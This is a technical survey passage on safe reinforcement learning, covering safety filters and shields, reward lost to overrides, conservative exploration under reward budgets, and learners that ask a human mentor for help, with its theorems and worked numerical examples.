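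ProSh needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need an estimate of the lowest achievable cost for every action. If that estimate is off by at most Δ, then

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ/(1−γ)

This is the same error term as for TS2C's reward values and SAILR's risks. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the limit, while the budgets in the experiments were 10 and 5. The bound is therefore weakest early in training, when the estimate is poor.

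Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks. It stayed within budget throughout on two tasks, and after a few steps on two more. On the remaining two, in which a robot had to steer around hazards, the average cost was below the budget, but the spread across three random seeds extended above it. Their proof that the shield does not exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

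### What a filter costs in reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce the learner's long-run performance, although many researchers expect safety filters to limit how good a learner can become. The benchmark is the best policy whose probability of failure is exactly zero.

Let G be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever happens. A perfect filter permits an action if all its possible outcomes lie in G, and replaces any other action with one that meets this condition. Write φ(s, a) for the action that is carried out when the learner proposes a. The best value the learner can reach under the filter satisfies

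V(s) = maximum over all actions a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × (average of V over the next state)]

and the value of the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = maximum over safe actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the next state)]

The filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones, so the values of φ(s, a) are exactly the safe actions, and the two maxima are equal. With γ below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the two values are equal in every state of G. If training stops within ε of the best value under the filter, the combined policy is also within ε of the best safe policy.

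The replacement action doesn't have to be a good one. Suppose braking is worth 97, steering is worth 99, and accelerating is unsafe. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, choosing to accelerate is also worth 97. The learner therefore learns to steer, which is what the best safe policy does.

The theorem requires every run to start in G, rewards to be bounded, and the dynamics and the filter not to change over time. The learning algorithm also has to converge to the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for most neural networks. Disturbances have to be bounded too. If a gust of wind could have any strength, failure might be possible from every state, and G would then be empty.

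The filter must also be present during training and afterwards. When Yun and colleagues trained the quadrotor's learner without their filter and added it only after training, there were still no violations, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no run was safe.

The hardest condition to meet is that the filter must be perfect. A filter that relies on one particular fallback permits only what that fallback can recover from, which is usually less than G. The same proof shows that the learner can match the best policy that stays within the fallback's recoverable set. Yun and colleagues state this limit for their method. Suppose one route gives a reward of 1.5 per step but passes a point where a car could steer out of trouble but not brake in time, and every other route gives 1. If γ = 0.99 and the fallback can only brake, the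 learner gets a discounted return of 100 instead of 150, however long it trains.

Errors in the model can make the filter wrongly permit an action, which breaks the safety guarantee, or wrongly block one, which can cut off an entire route. Oh and colleagues do not say how much reward can be lost with a nearly perfect filter, but the floor that Wagener and colleagues proved relative to the best safe policy gives some idea. Its allowance for overrides is zero with a perfect filter but grows quickly with the probability that the best safe policy would trigger an override.

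In the theorem, the filter is part of the environment, so the learner attributes whatever happens after an override to the action it proposed. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that if a poor filter sometimes lets unsafe actions through, the learner may get stuck proposing them because of their high reward. RECREG instead assigns a value of zero to every blocked proposal. This works if rewards are never negative, as their proof assumes. With negative rewards, zero would be higher than the value of anything the rule permits, so the learner would learn to propose actions that get overridden.

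Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a small simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square of walls. One filter simulated the learner's action followed by up to 100 steps of a trained fallback policy, and permitted the action if the car came nearly to a stop without a collision. Training with this filter produced no safety violations in five runs per task. A second filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods, and on the circling task the learner also improved much faster with the first filter.

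These results only partly support the theorem. Nobody checked that the filters were close to perfect, and the filter with no violations used the simulator as its model, so it had no model error. The fallback also needed 2 million training steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the learner, and the violation counts exclude the fallback's steps.

### Reward lost during recovery

The theorem describes the end of training. During training, a clumsy fallback can keep the learner from ever finding the better policy. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues give an example in which a goal lies behind two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. Whenever the learner approaches an opening, the ordinary fallback pushes it back outside. Most learners trained this way never got past the first wall.

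Banerjee and colleagues replace the fallback's action with a plan. When the rule blocks the learner's action, a planner searches for the highest-reward sequence of n actions that stays within states from which the ordinary fallback could still recover. If the planner finds no such sequence, the ordinary fallback acts. The induction proof therefore still holds.

The recovery regret measures the loss from overrides. Each overridden step contributes the value of the best action minus the value of the action taken, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and every other step contributes zero. The regret is the average of these contributions over all steps, with later steps weighted less. By the performance difference lemma, overrides reduce the total return by the effective horizon times the regret.

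Their theorem limits the regret to a constant times γⁿ, provided that the planner has unlimited time to search. The planner scores a plan by adding the exact rewards of its n steps to γⁿ times the learner's value estimate for everything after them. Errors in that estimate are therefore also multiplied by γⁿ, which is where the factor in the bound comes from. For the regret to vanish as n grows, the best policy must also stay within the recoverable states, since the planner is not allowed to leave them.

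Regret shrinks exponentially with the number of planning steps, n, but slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the n = 5 used in the experiments leaves 95 percent of the error. Reducing it to 10 percent would take about 230 steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with n. The planner already took 0.4 seconds per decision with n = 5. A real car at 20 m/s travels 8 m in that time, and the recoverability check would have to account for that distance.

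In practice the planner helped far more than the bound suggests. In eight tasks with moving obstacles, average overrides per run fell from 90 to 21. In the hardest version of the rotating-walls task, the return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Part of the improvement came from the learner, which trained on the planner's actions and so learned to get through the openings. The method needs a perfect, deterministic model, and an error in the model would affect both the safety check and the plan.

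### When a human proposes the actions

The proposals can also come from a person, as in the safety filter for AI-assisted motor racing that Oh, Lidard and colleagues presented in 2025. The induction proof still holds because it doesn't depend on who proposes the actions. The filter also doesn't need information about the driver's goal, because whether a car can still stop depends only on the car and the road. IDA's copilot, by contrast, had to compare values for every possible goal.

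The theorem about reward does not carry over because it relies on a learner that has adapted fully to the filter, which a human may never do. According to Oh and colleagues, earlier studies found that even automatic policies that were unaware of the filter kept attempting the same unsafe action and triggering the same override, so the system moved back and forth. A driver who keeps pressing the accelerator behind a slow lorry could produce the same effect.

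A perfect filter may also be unpleasant to drive with because it is so permissive. In the braking example, it still lets the driver accelerate when the obstacle is 43.3 m away, then brakes with full force a tenth of a second later. The backup barrier function would start limiting the acceleration at 72 m and increase the braking gradually. That is gentler but also interferes with drivers who would have braked in time on their own.

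## Overriding when total reward or progress falls behind the fallback's

RECREG and ProSh give the learner a budget of risk or cost, while conservative exploration budgets reward. At every moment, the learner's expected total reward so far must be at least a fraction 1−α of the fallback's. TS2C gets its return floor by limiting every step, whereas conservative exploration lets the learner build up a margin above the floor and use it later to try an action that may earn much less than the fallback's.

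### The reward budget

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the rule with a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10 percent down on its usual revenue. They model this as a bandit problem. In every round the learner picks one of several options, each with an unknown average reward, and the choice has no effect on later rounds. The current website is the fallback. If it earns μ per round on average, then

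budget = (expected reward so far) − (1−α) × μ × (rounds so far)

and the budget must never be negative. Each round in which the fallback acts adds αμ.

Suppose the fallback earns 10 per episode and α = 0.1. Every episode raises the requirement by 9, so a fallback episode adds 1 to the budget and a trial that earns nothing subtracts 9. Nine fallback episodes therefore offset one such trial. After those ten episodes the total is 90, which is 90 percent of the 100 that the fallback would have earned. A trial that earns 5 reduces the budget by 4, and one that earns 12 adds 3.

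Because a trial's reward isn't known beforehand, Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, uses two estimates for each option. The optimistic estimate is the average reward observed so far plus a margin, and the pessimistic estimate is that average minus the margin, which shrinks as trials accumulate. The algorithm proposes the option with the highest optimistic estimate, then recalculates the budget using the pessimistic estimates for the proposal and all earlier trials. If the result is negative, the fallback acts. An untried option has a pessimistic estimate of zero, the lowest average that Wu and colleagues allow, so it can't be tried until the fallback has acted for nine rounds.

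As long as the margins hold, the true budget is at least as large as the pessimistic one. A permitted trial then can't make the true budget negative, and a fallback round only raises it. The designer chooses the probability that all the margins hold in every round, such as 95 percent.

This pessimism requires many fallback rounds when rewards are noisy. Suppose the fallback earns 0.5 on average, the only alternative earns 0.6, and single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Trying the alternative loses no reward on average. But with α = 0.1, 95 percent confidence and the simpler of the paper's two formulas for the margin, the algorithm needs about 1,500 fallback rounds to offset its uncertainty, even if the observed averages match the true ones.

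### What the constraint costs

The usual measure of learning speed is regret, the reward lost compared with choosing the best option in every round. With K alternatives and n rounds, a good unconstrained algorithm has a regret of order √(nK), ignoring logarithmic factors. Conservative UCB adds a term of order K/(αμ). A cruder method, which first saves enough reward to cover all its later exploration, instead multiplies the regret by 1/(αμ). For K = 4, α = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the added term is 80 for any number of rounds, while the cruder method spends about 4,000 of 10,000 rounds saving, or 40,000 of 1,000,000.

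A rough calculation shows why some such loss of reward is unavoidable. Take an alternative that earns either Δ more or Δ less than the fallback, where Δ is well above αμ. With a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 1/Δ² trials to tell which. If the alternative is worse, those trials lose about 1/Δ in total, and making up that loss takes 1/(Δαμ) fallback rounds. If it is better, each of those fallback rounds forgoes Δ. The total forgone reward is then 1/(αμ) whatever Δ is, and K alternatives multiply it by K.

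Wu and colleagues prove that, for any method that meets the constraint, some set of average rewards leads to a regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ) and √(nK)/7.2. In the example with 10,000 rounds, the second term is larger, at 28, so the whole bound comes from ordinary learning. With α = 0.001, the first term rises to 155.

The bound applies even to a learner that has to meet the constraint only at the end. Timing still matters in practice, because a learner that has to accumulate reward first can't explore early. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) proves that the constraint reduces reward less if the learner has to meet it only at occasional checkpoints.

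### When actions have lasting effects

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) replaces the fixed default option with a policy that accounts for each round's circumstances. Extending this to reinforcement learning is harder. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the fallback may not rebuild the budget if the learner has left the system in a bad state. Suppose a stock manager who follows the fallback normally earns 10 a month, but the learner lets the warehouse run empty. If the fallback earns only 4 a month while it restocks and the requirement still rises by 9, the budget shrinks by 5 a month even with the fallback in full control.

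This difficulty does not arise if every episode begins in the same state. The constraint then compares the sum of the expected returns of the policies used so far with what the fallback would have earned over the same number of episodes, and the nine-for-one example still holds. To evaluate a new policy before using it, the learner calculates the policy's return from an estimated model of the environment and subtracts a margin for transitions it has rarely observed.

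Without such resets, the algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues considers every model that is consistent with its data. It proposes the policy with the highest long-run average reward in the most favourable model, then evaluates that policy in the least favourable one. It also deducts an allowance for bad starting states at each change of policy. (The printed test compares earlier rewards with the fallback's full average instead of a fraction 1−α of it. Taken literally, this would prevent the fallback from ever adding to the budget.)

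The proof assumes that, under any policy, the average time to get from any state to any other is finite. A car that can be wrecked violates this assumption, since no policy can get it back on the road after a wreck. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether the assumption is necessary.

They also considered and rejected a constraint on the reward actually received, because even the best policy can violate it through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) does guarantee received reward, but for bandits with a default option that gives a fixed reward.

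In a simulated stock-control problem, the constrained algorithm never violated its constraint at any value of α, while the unconstrained one often did early on, especially for small α. The fallback earned 94 percent of the best possible average. The constrained algorithm also re-evaluated its earlier policies as data came in. This improves the estimates, but the proof about learning speed doesn't cover it. The algorithm also needs a table of all states and actions, which is impractical for a car. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) examines how to do without a model.

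For problems with resets, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much saving is necessary. Suppose that over n trial episodes a learner falls ξ√n behind the best policy, where ξ measures how hard the problem is. If the best policy earns Δ more per episode than the fallback, it earns Δ + αμ more than the requirement. The learner's shortfall against the requirement is then

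ξ√n − n(Δ + αμ)

This grows at first, peaks at ξ²/(4(Δ + αμ)), and then shrinks as the learner improves. Each fallback episode covers αμ of the peak and costs Δ in regret, so the constraint costs

ξ²Δ / (4αμ(αμ + Δ))

in total, however long the learner continues afterwards. Let the fallback earn 10, the best policy 12, and ξ be 12. With α = 0.1, the shortfall peaks at 12 after four trials, and twelve fallback episodes cover it at a cost of 24. With α = 0.01, the learner needs 171 fallback episodes, at a cost of 343.

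For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ξ² is of order H³SA. Yang and colleagues prove that every method incurs a loss of at least this order in the worst case, the first such lower bound for reinforcement learning. They also prove that their own method matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

### One catastrophic episode

In the example, the nine fallback episodes build up enough budget for a trial that earns nothing, whether the car stands still throughout or hits a wall at the first corner. The constraint loosens further as the learner succeeds. A learner that has earned 12 per episode for 1,000 episodes has a budget of 3,000, enough for 333 episodes in a row that earn nothing.

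Suppose the designer deducts 100 for a crash. A trial that crashes at once then earns 109 less than the required 9, so the learner has to wait for 109 fallback episodes before it may try a policy that might do this every time. The penalty delays such trials but doesn't forbid them. Because the budget counts expected reward, some dangerous policies don't reduce it at all. A policy that crashes at once in 1 percent of episodes and earns 12 in the rest averages 10.88, which is above the required 9, so the learner may use it indefinitely, although it will almost certainly crash sooner or later.

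Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, do not let surplus reward from one episode make up for a shortfall in another. The expected return of each episode's policy must not fall below a fixed floor. Their method, StepMix, lets the fallback control the first steps of an episode and the learner the rest. It finds the earliest handover at which a pessimistic estimate of the expected return still meets the floor, then lets the learner start one step sooner with some probability. For example, if the floor is 9 and the estimate is 9.6 for a handover after step 3 and 8.1 for one after step 2, the learner controls step 3 with probability 0.4, which brings the estimate to exactly 9.

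Such a floor on expected return blocks a policy that is certain to crash, but not one that crashes 1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not be damaged while it learns to walk, and the floor can't ensure that in every episode.

A variant called EpsMix meets the floor only on average. Before each episode, it randomly picks either the learner or the fallback to control the whole episode. If the fallback earns 10 per episode and the learner might earn nothing, then with a floor of 9, EpsMix picks the learner with probability 1/10. This matches the nine-for-one rule on average, but the learner's episode may come before the fallback's nine.

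In a test problem with five states and three steps per episode, neither method violated the floor, while an unconstrained learner violated it in early episodes. The StepMix paper's formula for the extra regret is at least 1 + Δ/(αμ) times the lower bound by Yang and colleagues, although the paper describes the extra regret as within a constant factor of that bound. In the example above, 1 + Δ/(αμ) is 3 for α = 0.1 and 21 for α = 0.01.

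Two recent bandit papers tighten the constraint in other ways. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires each choice to have an expected reward of at least 1−α times the fallback's. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) keeps a cumulative limit but lets the permitted loss grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. From round 10 to round 1,000, a purely logarithmic limit triples, while a limit of 10 percent of the fallback's total reward grows a hundredfold.

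### Handing control back when progress stalls

Some fallbacks, such as a simple controller that swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there, earn little reward but provably reach a goal. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) combines such a fallback with a trained learner that usually earns more reward but might never reach the goal.

The wrapper grew out of an earlier method, CALF (Critic as a Lyapunov Function). A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. CALF builds one from the learner's value estimate (the "critic") and trains the learner while the learner acts, solving a constrained optimisation problem at every step. The wrapper needs no further training or optimisation.

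The method stores a record, initially the value estimate for the first state. If the estimate for the current state exceeds the record by at least ν, the learner acts and the estimate becomes the new record. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the learner may still act with a probability that shrinks over time, such as λ^t at step t. The later version in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) normally also gives the fallback sole control inside the goal region.

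By the theorem, if the fallback eventually reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1−ε, the wrapped policy does too. This is because the learner acts only finitely many times. For example, if the value estimate starts at −100 and can't exceed 0, and ν is 1, the record can rise at most 100 times. With λ = 0.99, the random chances give the learner at most 100 more steps on average. After the learner's last action, only the fallback acts, and it brings the system to the goal.

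The value estimate doesn't have to be accurate for this. It only needs an upper limit, which the designer can impose by capping it. When Malaniya and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of up to 200 times ν, the wrapped policy still reached the goal in every trial.

The fallback, however, has to be better than the theorem suggests. If its choices depend only on the current state, it can meet the assumption only if it reaches the goal from every state with probability 1, which rules out a car that can get stuck in a ditch. Suppose the fallback had a 1 percent chance of never reaching the goal from some state. In a run that is going to fail, the chance of still reaching the goal must fall towards zero, so the system passes through states where that chance is below 99 percent. This violates the assumption, which requires at least 99 percent from every state.

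The theorem also doesn't bound the time taken to reach the goal. Malaniya and colleagues prove such bounds under further assumptions, including a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal, but the bounds are loose. Suppose the fallback halves the expected distance to the goal every ten steps and always starts within ten times the distance that counts as close enough. Alone, it has at least a 90 percent chance of getting close enough within 67 steps. With the 100 records and λ = 0.99 from above, the bound guarantees the wrapped policy the same probability only after about 130,000 steps.

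The experiments used episodes of 200 to 1,500 steps in four simulated tasks, with learners from early, middle and late stages of training. In the setting called Guarded, the random chances alone would give the learner about a tenth of the steps. The table lists some of the average returns, with the share of 100 trials that ended at the goal in brackets:

| Task and learner | Fallback alone | Learner alone | Guarded wrapper |
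|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, late | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Pole on a cart, late | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, late | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, early | −660 (100%) | −5,824 (5%) | −1,889 (100%) |

The wrapper guarantees arrival but not a minimum return. The combination often earned more than either policy alone when the learner was well trained, but it could earn much less than the fallback with a poor learner. Even without the random chances, the early underwater learner controlled 11 percent of steps and reduced the return from −660 to −1,148.

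More generous settings could also leave the fallback too little time. In a task where a robot could collect a treasure before driving to its goal, the robot reached the goal in only 6 percent of trials under a setting meant to give the late-stage learner at least 70 percent of the steps. Guarded reached the goal in every trial of every task, at all three stages of training. Learners trained with a penalty for missing the goal and run without a fallback succeeded in 0 to 97 percent of trials early in training, depending on which of the four tasks they faced, and in 99 to 100 percent late in training.

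Malaniya and colleagues caution that the wrapper neither detects nor prevents collisions, so these success rates don't measure safety. A car that hit a guard rail but still reached its destination would count as a success.

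## Learners that ask a human for help

The override rules described so far require advance information about how likely the fallback is to take an action, what the action is worth, how risky it is, or where it leads. A surgical robot operating on a patient with unusual anatomy may have none of this information. The learner then has to notice that the situation is unfamiliar and ask the fallback, usually a human, what to do. Papers on this subject call the fallback a mentor or an advisor.

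### Why trial and error cannot be safe

Suppose a learner has to go through one of two doors that look the same. Behind one it earns 1 on every step, and behind the other it earns nothing and can never leave. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. With γ = 0.99, the return is either 100 or 0. A learner that picks the left door with probability 0.7 expects 70 if the left door is the good one and 30 if it isn't, and no way of choosing guarantees an expected return above 50. Trying a door reveals which one was right, but too late for the learner to use the information.

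Most theories of learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that every mistake can be undone, as Garcelon and colleagues do for conservative exploration, and others return the system to its starting state after each episode. Others compare the learner only with the best policy from its current state. A learner behind the bad door then counts as perfect, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

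If the fallback knows the right door, the learner needs to ask only once. But a car rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it is hard for the learner to ask often enough to be safe without asking all the time.

### Keeping the total risk small

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers only irreversible failure, not reward. At each of T steps, the learner's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps. The learner's shortfall is the fallback's chance minus its own. The learner never observes the probabilities, and learns only by asking what the fallback would do.

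The aim is for both the shortfall and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual aim of having the *average* loss approach zero, which a learner can meet even if its total risk keeps growing.

The learner can't apply an earlier answer to a new situation without some link between the two. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, meaning that if the fallback chose an action in one situation, taking the same action in another situation at distance x is at most Lx riskier than what the fallback would do there, for some constant L.

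Even so, they prove that a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, although the fallback never would. In their construction, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into many short sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe, and the other has a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at both ends. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

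With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 32,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action never has a risk above 0.0016 percent. But the learner asks no questions in at least 97 percent of the sections, so it can only guess there. If it guesses wrong half of the time, it has about a 98 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

### When asking less becomes possible

The construction works because the fallback's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d. With two actions, d is the largest number of situations in which every combination of actions is produced by some policy in the class. For example, suppose each policy in the class brakes when the gap ahead is below a certain distance, and this distance varies between policies. At any single gap, some policies brake and others keep going. But no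 policy brakes at a long gap and keeps going at a shorter one, so d is 1.

They also assume that situations are not too concentrated, meaning that for some σ, a set that makes up 1 percent of all situations comes up with a probability of at most 1/σ percent. The bounds grow with 1/σ, and σ would be tiny for a car because its next position follows almost exactly from its current one. Situations can be arbitrary if the class instead has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, but even the braking rule does not meet that condition.

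The algorithm in the 2025 paper keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and uses it to propose an action. It then searches its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the fallback chose that action. If that situation is more than a threshold ε from the current one, the algorithm asks the fallback what to do, copies it and stores the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at about k randomly chosen steps and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.

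The two kinds of question limit different things. The random ones limit how often the learner departs from the fallback's policy. On the k steps with a random question, its proposals are wrong about d log k + 1/σ times, so over all T steps they are wrong about T/k times as often. The questions about unfamiliar situations limit the damage, because any action that passes the distance test is at most Lε riskier than the fallback's own. Multiplying the two gives

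shortfall ≤ Lε × (T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ)

up to a constant factor. (This version adds up the extra risks of the individual steps.) For situations described by n numbers, the paper sets ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With n = 1, a million steps, and L, d, σ and the unstated constants all set to 1, the learner asks roughly 32,000 random questions and 2,000 questions about unfamiliar situations. It departs from the fallback's policy about 360 times, and each departure adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the shortfall is at most 0.36. The earlier paper's algorithm would need on the order of 100,000 questions.

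The shortfall shrinks with T only because a designer planning a longer run chooses a smaller ε. The accumulated risk never goes down within a run. For 100 million steps, the same calculation gives a million random questions and a limit of 0.15.

More dimensions make this far worse, because stored answers have to cover the whole space of situations. The leading term of the bound on questions gives:

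| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over 1 million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

For a car that makes ten decisions per second, 100 million steps is 116 days of continuous driving, and a trillion is about 3,200 years. Ten numbers would barely describe the car and two nearby cars. Plaut and colleagues concede that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

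Recorded data might greatly reduce the number of questions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert and hands back control when conditions look unfamiliar. Its guarantee covers the cost of the whole episode, including the part the expert completes. But the data requirement is also large. To pick a policy from a fixed class, the learner needs on the order of log(size of the class)/ε³ labelled examples, where ε here is the permitted excess cost. For 1,000 candidate policies and ε = 0.01, that is on the order of seven million examples.

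A learner with no one to ask can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that this option is enough to make the average loss approach zero when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to explore, and this guarantee is impossible.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still get very little reward, so the 2025 paper (journal version by Plaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to total reward. It compares the learner's total with that of a separate run in which the fallback acts throughout, so a learner behind the bad door gets no credit for doing as well as it can there.

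The algorithm stays the same. The learner never observes risks or rewards, so its behaviour does not depend on the definition of catastrophe. The limit on the shortfall, say r, therefore holds for every admissible definition at once. Plaut and colleagues use this to show that at any step, the learner's probability of being in any given set of states is at most r below the fallback's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner loses at most r per step from being in worse states, or rT over T steps, plus at most 1 for each departure from the fallback's policy.

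In the example with a million steps, this comes to about 360,000. If the fallback earns a reward of 1 at every step, its undiscounted total is a million, and the learner is guaranteed about 640,000.

The extension requires a stronger form of local generalization, in which the next states, as well as the risks, must be similar. Suppose a driver brakes when the gap is under 40 m and coasts otherwise. At a gap of 39.99 m, coasting is hardly more dangerous than braking, so the condition on risk is plausible. But braking and coasting lead to different speeds, so the condition on next states fails. A different description of the situation could place 39.99 m and 40.01 m far apart, but its designer must already know where the driver starts to brake.

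Both papers compare the learner with the fallback, which may be far from optimal. Because the learner does not use reward, it has no way to find a better policy. In the overtaking example, it would learn to stay behind the slow vehicle. It would also learn the fallback's dangerous habits. If the fallback has a 37 percent chance of getting through a run, the learner is guaranteed a chance of 37 percent minus the shortfall. Plaut and colleagues write that if an application has no fallback who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

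Their theorems also require the fallback to always give the same answer in the same situation. A human who occasionally makes mistakes does not meet this requirement, even if the mistakes are harmless.

### Learning from an advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy's earlier theory compares the learner with the best possible policy. It requires that, in every state, the fallback never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward, and that it takes an optimal action with probability above some minimum p. Someone who chooses at random among the safe actions meets both conditions, even if this earns little reward.

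The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes the environment and the fallback's behaviour. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the fallback might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates the step to the fallback and updates the probabilities according to what the fallback does. It drops any hypothesis that becomes too improbable.

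In the two-door example, the first hypothesis is that the left door is good and the fallback uses it, and the second is that the right door is good and the fallback uses that one. Neither door passes the check, so the learner delegates. The fallback goes left, which rules out the second hypothesis, so the learner never has to delegate this choice again.

This resembles EGPO's test, except that any probability above zero is enough, because Kosoy assumes a fallback error rate of exactly zero.

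The number of questions grows only as the fourth root of the effective horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires ten times as many questions. The loss, as a share of the highest possible return, shrinks by the same factor. Each question is worth asking because its answer rules out hypotheses or makes some less likely, and a finite list of hypotheses contains only limited uncertainty.

The starting point is demanding, though. Suppose there are two hypotheses and two actions, p is 0.1, recoverable mistakes cost nothing, and the theorem's unstated constant is 1. At γ = 0.99 the bound is vacuous. Limiting the loss to 10 percent takes an effective horizon of about 5 million steps, and the learner then asks at most 6,700 questions with a probability of at least 80 percent. With ten hypotheses, the horizon has to be about 280 billion steps. (Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound as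 linear in the number of states. As printed, it depends on the number of hypotheses, and the states matter only through the cost of recoverable mistakes.)

The learner can greatly outperform a cautious fallback, but it cannot handle one that makes fatal mistakes. The true hypothesis assigns zero probability to the fallback taking any trap action, so if the fallback takes one even once, the learner rules out that hypothesis and may then treat the action as safe. A driver who never overtakes also violates the assumptions if overtaking is optimal, because p would be zero.

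*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested how unreliable experts affect learners that similarly choose hypotheses at random. At worst, data from an expert who was often mistaken gave no benefit. An adversarial expert could make learning slower than with no expert data by convincing the learner that it was in a different world.

### The pessimistic learner

Kosoy's learner needs a short list of hypotheses, but the learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) can use an infinite list, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. This learner gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it with experience. It then selects the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches β, such as 95 percent, and chooses the policy whose worst-case return across them is highest.

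Such a learner avoids anything new, so it also needs a rule for when to ask for help. At each step it draws one model of the environment and one of the fallback at random, according to their probabilities. It delegates if the fallback would earn more in that environment than the learner's worst-case return plus a random margin. It also delegates whenever its worst-case return is zero. For example, if it faces two unknown doors, each is fatal in some plausible model, so its worst-case return is zero and it asks for help.

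The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event E, take the true model of the environment and construct a twin that agrees with it until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can separate the two, so the twin keeps the same probability relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the learner considers, and causing E has a worst-case return of zero. The learner therefore does something else or delegates. Over its whole lifetime, the probability that it causes E for the first time is at most

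(1−β)/(cw)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's probability divided by the true model's.

Nobody, including the fallback, has to describe E in advance or recognise it as dangerous, as long as the fallback's own behaviour never leads to E. A supervisor who has to spot a dangerous plan and interrupt it needs much more insight than the fallback does.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, a β of 95 percent gives a limit of 500, which is vacuous. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes a β of 99.9999 percent. Letting the fallback act for a long initial period helps, because the true model then starts with a higher probability. But the theorem applies to harmless new events as well as disasters. As β approaches 1, the learner becomes almost certain never to take an action that the fallback would never take. A self-driving car, for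 example, would almost certainly never overtake if its fallback never does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's return eventually matches or exceeds the fallback's. In one example, the fallback chooses with equal probability between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the learner eventually chooses the better action more than half of the time.

They also prove that the probability of asking approaches zero, but they give no rate. The probability could fall as 1/t at step t, which would mean roughly 14 questions in a million steps, or as 1/log t, which would mean roughly 79,000. The general version of the learner also requires far too much computation to run.

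The theorem covers only the learner's own actions, so it still holds if the fallback causes a disaster. After that, the disaster has a precedent, and the theorem no longer protects against the learner repeating it.

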